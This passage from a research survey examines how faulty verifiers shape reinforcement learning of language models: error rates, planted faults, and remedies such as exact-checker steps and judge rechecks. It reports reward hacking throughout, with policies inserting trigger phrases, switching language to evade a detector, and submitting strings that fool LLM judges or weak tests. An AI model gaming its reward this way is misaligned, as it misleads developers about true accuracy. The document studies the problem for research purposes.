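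In a separate experiment, *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) rewarded responses if and only if they contained the word "python", whether or not the answer was correct. Within 20 steps, Qwen2.5-Math-7B was writing code in more than 99% of its responses. Its mathematics scores rose, but models outside the Qwen2.5-Math family improved little.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B already wrote code in 65% of its responses to MATH-500, although it had no way to run it. Those responses were correct 60.9% of the time and the rest 28.0%, so the word "python" had a positive conditional advantage. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B was less accurate when it wrote code (39.9%) than when it didn't (61.5%). When Shao and colleagues made models begin their responses with "Let's solve this using Python," the mathematical model's accuracy rose from 49.4% to 64.4% and the general model's fell from 41.6% to 22.2%.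 Possible contamination makes the size of the mathematical model's gain uncertain, but the same word clearly elicits different behavior from different models.

### When the error rate misleads

A verifier's initial error rate would have predicted these outcomes poorly. Before training, at most about 15% of OLMo's wrong responses could have contained "reason step by", so the checker that accepted them had a J of at least 0.85, yet the policy trained with it collapsed. OLMo still reached 87.4% with a checker that accepted half of all wrong answers at random and had a J of only 0.5.

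Two other results show this more directly. In the first, Egashira and colleagues halved the range of accepted near misses, so the checker accepted errors on only one side of the right answer. Every wrong answer this checker accepts would also have passed with the full range, so its initial false positive rate was lower. Yet both models did worse, and OLMo did much worse.

Egashira and colleagues suggest that accepting errors on only one side of the right answer pushes the policy to overestimate or underestimate. Suppose the right answer is 1,000 and the policy makes small errors. If the checker accepts anything from 900 to 1,100, the safest target is 1,000, the middle of the range. If the checker accepts only 1,000 to 1,100, a policy that aims at 1,000 gets no reward whenever its answer is slightly low, so the safest target is 1,050.

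In the second experiment, the checker rejected every response that a language-detection program classified as English. At the start almost all responses were in English, so the false negative rate was close to 100% and the policy received almost no reward for correct answers. Measured at that point, the checker was nearly useless, but it only delayed learning. Qwen began to answer in Chinese, and OLMo inserted repetitive English words that made the language detector misclassify its responses. In both cases the false negative rate fell quickly, and the policies then learned arithmetic.

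The policies recovered because they could avoid the error. They couldn't have avoided it if the checker had rejected every answer to a whole class of questions, as a rule-based checker does when it can't parse the reference answers.

Errors can also change each other's effects. Egashira and colleagues combined the rejection of English with the reward for "Certainly", and let the rejection take priority. This only delayed Qwen, because its Chinese answers didn't contain the English word, but OLMo collapsed completely, although neither error had made it collapse on its own.

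The error rate still matters. In another set of runs, when the checker accepted responses with "python" 80% of the time, training was much slower but no longer collapsed completely. Qwen's accuracy fell at first and began to recover around step 100. At 50%, neither policy exploited the word, and both learned almost as well as with the exact checker.

A simpler explanation for the result at 50% than Gupta and Joshi's is that a correct answer always earns the reward, while the trigger earns it only half the time. As the policy becomes good at sums, solving them earns more reward than using the trigger. Gupta and Joshi attribute the result to a conditional advantage that is too low, but conditional advantage depends on the exact checker's rewards, so it is the same however often the faulty checker rewards the trigger.

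A judge that accepts a trigger less than half the time can still be unsafe, as the policy that submitted brackets to Huang and colleagues' judge showed. A policy can find strings that a real judge accepts more reliably, but it can't do this when a coin toss decides.

Some predictable false positives are difficult to trigger. One checker accepted any response whose length fell within a set range. Policies usually had trouble targeting that range, the false positive rate mostly stayed below 30%, and learning was only delayed. Learning plateaued most severely when the range was near the length the policy would have settled on anyway.

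A very small numerical tolerance, however, was easier to exploit than it looks. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which could already get close to the right answers, collapsed under every tolerance the researchers tried except one part in ten thousand, where it plateaued. Xin's cascade also uses a tolerance of one part in ten thousand, which accepts few wrong answers to counting problems. But for the sum whose answer is 1043.9201, it accepts anything from about 1043.82 to 1044.02, so the policy can ignore most of the decimals.

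### Alternating with the exact checker

More training on the same faulty reward doesn't get a run past a plateau, since the policy already earns that reward on nearly every response. Egashira and colleagues therefore tried using the exact checker for some of the steps. When they used it once every 10 steps, the runs that would otherwise have plateaued kept improving, mostly with just a delay. With the "python" trigger, using it once every 10 steps only slowed the collapse, and preventing the collapse required using it every other step.

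In most of these runs, the policy still learned to include the trigger in every response, but it combined the trigger with a correct solution. Every response then earned the same reward from the faulty checker, so the steps that used it had no effect, and the policy learned arithmetic only from the exact steps. One exact step in 10 was enough to rescue a policy that wrote "Certainly", because it still produced many correct solutions for the exact checker to reinforce. It was not enough for a policy that wrote "python", which was losing correct solutions faster than the exact steps could restore them.

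The remaining trigger is a problem for later training and testing. The faulty checker accepts everything this policy writes, so a developer who uses it to measure progress will see a perfect score whatever the true accuracy. If training steps with the exact checker stop, the policy will learn nothing more, because the faulty checker rewards every answer equally.

The work required depends on what the exact checker is. For sums it is a trivial program, and a developer who had one would use it at every step. If the trusted verdicts came from people, they would have to grade 12,800 responses over a run of this size to supply verdicts at one step in 10, and 64,000 at one step in two. A developer would also have to know in advance which kind of fault the faulty checker had.

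It may help to choose which responses get a trusted check. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which the policy's own majority vote served as the answer key. Supplying correct labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the researchers targeted particular problems, but not when they chose the problems at random. Egashira and colleagues spread their exact steps evenly through training without trying to target them.

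### From sums to real verifiers

Within this setting, the pattern of delay, plateau and collapse appeared with three random seeds and two other training algorithms, except that one plateau became a slight decline. The much larger OLMo3-32B also showed the pattern, although the researchers could run only 250 steps. The task is therefore a bigger concern than model size, since all the experiments used the same kind of decimal sum.

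It is less certain whether a slow run was only delayed or had reached a plateau. The learning rate followed a cosine schedule, which normally shrinks the updates towards zero by the end of a run, so a slow run flattens out even if it could have kept improving. This hardly matters for the planted false positives, which left OLMo at around 50%, but it leaves open whether OLMo would have recovered the 13.5 points it lost to random rejections.

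In the phrase experiments, each phrase had only one run, and 18 of the runs hit a four-hour time limit before finishing their 300 steps. Every phrase appeared in at least 5% of the untrained model's responses, so the results are weak evidence about triggers that a policy writes only once in 10,000 attempts. A random string that fools a judge may be that rare. Rad and colleagues' theory predicts how GRPO responds to random errors, but Gupta and Joshi note that no theory yet does this for exploitable ones.

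The planted faults were also simpler than the weaknesses of real judges. The checker accepted "Certainly" regardless of what followed, so the policy gained no reward by dropping the rest of its solution. Zhao and colleagues' policy did drop it and wrote only "Thought Process:". Their judge probably rejected many responses in which a visibly wrong solution followed that phrase. If so, stopping early avoided that risk, and an opening phrase that normally comes before good solutions can lead to collapse even when its conditional advantage before training suggests a plateau at worst.

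The weak MBPP tests, which Zhang's policy never learned to exploit, also made systematic errors, but each error was tied to one task. The faults Egashira and colleagues planted applied to every question, and a judge that wrongly rewards a stock phrase often does so on every question too. In Gupta and Joshi's account of biases planted in a rubric judge, policies took longer to exploit the biases that had less to do with the task, which suggests that the link between a trigger and good work also matters outside arithmetic.

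## What the cases share, where they differ, and what a verifiable reward guarantees

In the planted-fault experiments, the researchers chose the errors themselves. For real verifiers, published error rates run from 0% to above 90%, and they often measure different things. In October 2026, Gupta and Joshi collected many of these rates from 58 studies, which they found through keyword searches and the reference lists of four papers. They compare only the direction of the errors and the general course of training, because the studies differ too much in models, budgets and standards of correctness to compare sizes.

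### Measured rates side by side

In the table, each rate is a share of whatever the fifth column names.

| Study | Verifier | What it judged | Source of truth | Share of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Three rule-based checkers | Stored maths answers | GPT-4o, compared with people | Correct answers | 7% to 14% rejected |
| Xu and colleagues | Prime Verifier | Answers it had rejected | Two language models in agreement | Rejected answers | 38.5% correct |
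| Xin | Four rule-based checkers | Rewritten answer keys | The rewriting rule | Rewrites in scope | 5% to 46% rejected |
| Cai and colleagues | Rule-based checker | 500 MATH-500 answers | Apparently Math-Verify | All answers | 10.4% wrongly rejected, 0% wrongly accepted |
| Cai and colleagues | LLM judge | The same 500 answers | Apparently Math-Verify | All answers | 16.2% wrongly rejected, 33.6% wrongly accepted |
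| Cai and colleagues | Rule-based checker | Rollouts in training | TinyV, adjusted for its own errors | Correct rollouts | About 78% rejected |
| Li, Li and colleagues | xVerify-8B | Long maths responses | People | Correct; wrong | 44% rejected; 3.8% accepted |
| El Mansouri and colleagues | AceMath-7B-RM | Correct and corrupted responses | The corruption | Correct; wrong | 39.2% rejected; 2.0% accepted |
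| Zhang | Original MBPP tests | Programs from an untrained model | Additional tests | Accepted programs | 15.3% failed the additional tests |
| Rajan, cited by Gupta and Joshi | SWE-bench Verified tests | Code changes known to be wrong | The attack's design | Sampled tasks | 28.5% accepted a wrong change |
| Zhao and colleagues | Qwen2.5-72B | Responses with no answer | The test's design | Empty responses | 66.8% accepted |
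| Huang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-72B | 13 kinds of fake answer | The test's design | Fake answers | 1.2% accepted |
| Mahmoud and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | Medical rubric criteria | Three language models | All criteria | 10.3% wrongly credited, 6.8% wrongly refused |

The rates for xVerify-8B, AceMath-7B-RM, Huang and colleagues' checkers, and the checker in Cai and colleagues' training runs are all shares of correct responses, so they are comparable as false negative rates. Two others need converting first. Xu and colleagues' 38.5% corresponds to a false negative rate of about 10%. Cai and colleagues' 10.4% corresponds to about 17%, if the model that wrote the 500 answers was as accurate as usual. Xin's rates can't be converted, because they weight every rewrite equally, however rarely a model would write it.

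The figures for programming tests aren't false positive rates either. Zhang's 15.3% is a share of accepted programs and includes some correct ones. The SWE-bench Verified figure is a share of tasks, and it falls to 18.4% when the attacker makes only one attempt per task.

Even rates with the same definition can differ widely for one model. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 66.8% of Zhao and colleagues' empty responses but 1.2% of Huang and colleagues' fake answers, and 0.4% of the fake answers that were empty symbols. The prompts probably explain much of the gap, since Zhao and colleagues lowered their figure to 11.6% by leaving the question out of the prompt.

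The source of truth matters most for the MATH-500 rows. The examples that Cai and colleagues publish list a Math-Verify verdict beside the other two, which suggests that one rule-based program graded another. If both wrongly accepted an answer, the error would not be counted, so the 0% false-positive rate may be slightly too low. Math-Verify may also have rejected some correct answers that the judge accepted, which would inflate the judge's false positives. But Math-Verify missed only 5% of correct MATH answers in Huang and colleagues' test, and that rate would explain only about 16 of the judge's 168 false positives.

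The 78% is far higher than any other false negative rate for a rule-based checker in mathematics. TinyV does not seem to have inflated it much by being too lenient. When Cai and colleagues tested TinyV on rejected rollouts, it accepted 93% of the correct ones and only 3% of the wrong ones, and adjusting for these errors lowered their estimate only from 78.5% to 78.0%. If the labels behind that test were right, the checker rejected most correct rollouts. The checker reads only the last box in a response, while TinyV reads the whole solution, so right answers outside a box may account for many of the rejections.

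### Do checkers reject and judges accept?

The most common verifiers follow the usual rule, with the answer-matching checkers in the table erring mainly by rejecting correct answers and general-purpose judges mainly by accepting wrong ones. But some programs also accept wrong work, including the MBPP tests and the logic checker that accepted lists of labels. And two language models, xVerify-8B and AceMath-7B-RM, had much higher false negative rates than false positive rates in the tests above. AceMath-7B-RM's low false positive rate was measured on artificially corrupted responses, though, which may be easier to recognise than a policy's own mistakes.

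Gupta and Joshi propose instead that the direction of a verifier's errors depends on what it checks and who built it. What it checks explains most of the pattern. An answer that exactly matches a correct reference is correct, but a correct answer can also be written in other forms, so exact comparison errs by rejecting. A correct program passes every fair test, but an incorrect program can also pass if the test suite is incomplete, so a fair but incomplete suite errs by accepting. The exceptions don't meet these conditions. A numerical tolerance accepts answers that don't match the reference, so it can accept wrong ones, and a test that requires a function named get_annotation can reject a correct program that uses another name.

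Who built the check is a weaker guide to how it will err. Gupta and Joshi's main evidence is that, in one study, most of the repair tests written by language models rejected a correct solution, but some SWE-bench tests, which people wrote, do the same. The builder matters more for judges, because training can make them more likely to accept wrong answers or to reject correct ones. On the same long maths responses, general-verifier erred mainly by accepting and xVerify-8B mainly by rejecting. Both are language models trained to check answers, so a developer could have learned which way each one erred only by testing it.

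A count of mistakes can also make a verifier look biased toward accepting or rejecting answers when it isn't. A verifier with equal false positive and false negative rates makes more false positives when most responses are wrong, and more false negatives when most are correct.

### Rewards for wrong answers

The MATH-500 rates show how much the policy's accuracy matters. The table takes Cai and colleagues' percentages at face value as false positive and false negative rates and applies them to 1,000 rollouts.

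| Verifier | Policy's accuracy | Correct rollouts rewarded | Wrong rollouts rewarded | Share of rewards for wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM judge | 5% | 42 of 50 | 319 of 950 | 88% |
| Rule-based checker | 5% | 45 of 50 | 0 of 950 | 0% |
| LLM judge | 80% | 670 of 800 | 67 of 200 | 9% |
| Rule-based checker | 80% | 717 of 800 | 0 of 200 | 0% |

The 88% and 9% of rewards that go to wrong answers are minimums, because the published percentages are shares of all 500 answers. If 188 of the 500 were wrong, as the model's usual accuracy implies, the judge accepted 89% of the wrong answers and rejected 26% of the correct ones. Wrong answers would then receive 96% and 23% of the rewards. A verifier that gave out rewards at random would give 95% and 20% of them to wrong answers, so this judge would be slightly worse than chance.

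A policy can still learn the right thing when a high share of rewards is misplaced. At the rates in the table, the judge rewards 84% of correct responses and 34% of wrong ones, so J is about 0.5 and the average update favours correct responses. The problem is groups with no correct responses, which make up about two thirds of groups of eight if the policy solves each question 5% of the time. In those groups, the judge accepts between two and three wrong responses on average and GRPO reinforces them, which does lasting harm mainly if the judge's errors are systematic.

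Ray warns that the rule-based checker's false positive rate of zero applies only to the responses in the test, not to every response a policy could write. Finding no false positives among 188 wrong answers is also compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.6%. At that rate and an accuracy of 5%, the checker would reward 15 wrong rollouts along with the 45 correct ones, so a quarter of all rewards would go to wrong answers. At 80% accuracy, it would reward only three wrong rollouts.

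### Three meanings of "verifiable"

In its weakest sense, "verifiable" means that a question has a correct answer. MATH-500 problems have one, but many of the medical questions that developers grade with rubrics don't. Even when a correct answer exists, the one in the dataset may be wrong. Gupta and Joshi cite errors in 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a set of programming tasks.

"Verifiable" can also mean that a program can compare a response with the answer. This sense excludes questions whose answers are definite but hard to match, such as "any odd number of participants". Xu and colleagues observe that developers often leave such questions out of training and evaluation. The remaining questions are the ones that suit the available software, so a model's score on them is weaker evidence of its ability in the rest of mathematics.

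In the strictest sense, a verifiable reward is 1 for every correct response and 0 for every wrong one. On the 500 stored answers, the rule-based checker rewarded only correct answers, but it also rejected some correct ones. The judge, with the same questions and reference answers, rejected some correct answers and accepted some wrong ones.

Formal proof comes closest to the strictest meaning of "verifiable". In Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a computer can check, a small program called the kernel verifies every step. But as Gupta and Joshi point out, the kernel certifies only that a proof establishes the formal statement, and someone has to translate the original problem into that statement. One audit they cite reports 4,833 faults in five Lean benchmarks, 398 of which the auditors confirmed by mechanical proof. Some of the faulty statements were empty and therefore too easy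 to prove, while others were impossible to prove. When another group used software to translate answers into Lean before proving them, the precision was 84.5%.

A reward can also agree with correctness most of the time without a reference answer. Some developers treat the majority answer in a group of rollouts as the correct one. In one experiment in the survey, the majority was right on only 37% of questions at the start of training, yet 92% of the rewards were right, because wrong answers rarely matched a wrong majority and so still got 0. This agreement may not last. In a majority-vote run by other researchers, reward accuracy fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 steps while the training reward kept rising.

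### The case for rule-based rewards

Rule-based rewards are defensible, even if they don't equal correctness, when a reward nearly always means a correct answer and rejecting some correct answers does little damage. Both conditions largely hold for mathematics problems with short answers. The checkers' precision was above 99%, and a policy can often avoid rejections by learning the notation the checker accepts. None of the training runs described above that used an ordinary answer-matching checker ended in reward hacking. In Cai and colleagues' main comparison, training with the rules also produced a better model than training with the LLM judge for all four base models.

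Rules also have practical advantages. They always give the same answer the same verdict, so a developer can reproduce a fault and fix it. The policy also can't sway them by claiming to have checked its work. Some researchers make stronger claims. Gupta and Joshi cite an earlier survey in which Srivastava and Aggarwal argue that a policy can't trick a compiler or a proof checker, and a paper on a training method called PRIME, which describes exact matching as unhackable.

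These stronger claims don't hold for rules in general. A policy can't get a compiler to accept a program that doesn't compile, but the reward usually depends on tests, which may check too little. Consistent verdicts can even help a policy exploit a fault, as happened with the logic checker and the tolerances planted in the arithmetic checker.

Rejecting correct answers also does more harm outside short-answer mathematics. Huang and colleagues trained a model on WebInstruct-Verified, a collection of general-science questions on which Math-Verify recognised only 47% of correct answers. Adding a judge raised the trained model's score by 3.6 points there, compared with 2.3 in mathematics.

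Whether rules outperform judges in training also depends on the judge. Cai and colleagues later trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with CompassVerifier-3B as the only reward source, and it averaged 32.7 on the six benchmarks, compared with 31.6 with rules. Training with their earlier judge had given an average of only 27.0. The gap between the two judges was several times the gap between the better judge and the rules.

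The precision figures count a right answer reached through faulty steps as correct. None of these experiments measured how often answer-matching checkers reward such answers.

Gupta and Joshi conclude that choosing rules because they resist hacking is sound, and that switching to a judge replaces a harmless error with a dangerous one only if the policy can trigger the judge's false positives. The second conclusion fits the evidence well. They base the first on the claim that false positives do more harm than false negatives at the same J, but the experiments with flipped rewards support that claim only for weak policies. The high precision of answer-matching checkers is a better reason to choose rules.

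### Remedies by kind of error

Researchers have usually tested each remedy against the error it was designed for. The table builds on Gupta and Joshi's comparison.

| Remedy | Error in the test | Tried in training? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct the update for known error rates | Random flips, format-dependent rejections, real verifiers | Yes | Gains of up to 6.7 points with real verifiers, but no help with wrong reference answers |
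| Let a judge recheck rejections | False negatives of rules | Yes | Usually 2 to 4 points gained, with losses for some models |
| Use a discriminative judge for the rechecks | Judge hacking | Yes, one run | No hacking |
| Fine-tune the judge on strings that fooled it | Empty and fake answers | Yes | No collapses, but newly found strings still work |
| Fine-tune the judge on unfinished solutions | Master keys | No | 0.1% of keys accepted |
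| Rename the objects in a task | Lists of labels | Yes, one run | Training reward stayed close to true reward |
| Use a judge of reasoning steps only when every rollout fails | Hacking of that judge | Yes | No hacking |
| Add tests | Weak test suites | Yes | Fewer false positives, no clear gain in accuracy |
| Recheck reference answers | Wrong reference answers | Yes | The only remedy that worked for this error |
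| Use an exact checker at some steps | Planted false positives | Yes | Plateaus became delays, but the trigger remained |
| Combine several judges | Shared errors, master keys | No | Small gains in one study, larger in another |
| Harden the graders of tool-use tasks | Exploits of the graders | No | Exploits fell from 6.5% to 0.8% |

Gupta and Joshi found only seven studies that tried a defence against exploitable false positives during training, each on one task or a few models. Two of the seven concern policies that could overwrite their own tests, and the other five deal with wrong verdicts from an intact verifier. No remedy has worked against random, systematic and exploitable errors together.

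A judge added to rescue correct answers that the checker rejects can also accept wrong ones. TinyV's developers did not report its false positive rate, but Cai and colleagues' test allows an estimate of the harm. In the earlier example of a policy that is right 30% of the time, the checker passes 42 correct answers and 700 wrong ones to the judge. At the measured rates, TinyV would accept 39 of the correct answers and 21 of the wrong ones, so about a third of the answers it accepted would be wrong. For a policy that is right 80% of the time, the share is about 5%. A developer might therefore add the judge only once the policy is fairly accurate, although nobody in these studies appears to have tried that.

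Some errors are cheaper to remove at the source than to correct during training. In one audit in the survey, an automated procedure repaired 9 of 11 exploitable programming tasks for $3.60.

Developers can combine remedies that address different errors. When Cai and colleagues used CompassVerifier-3B to recheck rejections, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 33.0. Adding the forward correction raised this to 34.9. Under heavy random noise, with J at 0.40, the same model averaged 30.5 with the correction and 14.5 without it, compared with 20.3 before training. But these experiments used a Qwen2.5-Math model, so possible contamination again makes the gains hard to interpret.

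### What studies should report

Gupta and Joshi end with a list of items that every training study should report. It includes the verifier's name, version, extraction settings and coverage, and a separate description of the program or model that grades the final benchmarks. Without that description, a reader can't tell whether a policy improved or only learned the notation that the grader accepts.

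Studies should also report both error rates, or J with a confidence interval, measured on the policy's own responses at the start and end of training. Measuring only at the start would have missed the bracket responses that Huang and colleagues found, which became common only after about 450 iterations. Studies should test for false positives and false negatives separately, and probe any LLM judge with responses designed to fool it.

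During training, researchers should track an oracle reward alongside the training reward. They should report the best and final checkpoints, the variation between random seeds, and the chance of a correct answer in one attempt and in several. The evaluation should cover more than one family of models and include benchmarks newer than the model. It should also include training runs with random rewards and with rewards for format alone.

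Gupta and Joshi recommend auditing the reference answers and releasing the individual verdicts along with the code. For rewards based on a majority vote, they recommend reporting the accuracy of both the rewards and the majority answers, because the rewards can be 92% accurate when only 37% of the majority answers are correct.

The list should also include who or what decided which responses were correct when the researchers measured the error rates, because GPT-4o, a panel of models and another rule-based checker can each make the same mistakes as the verifier. Researchers should also report how many wrong responses the test included. To be 95% confident that a verifier's false positive rate is below 1%, a researcher needs to test it on about 300 wrong responses and find that it accepts none of them.
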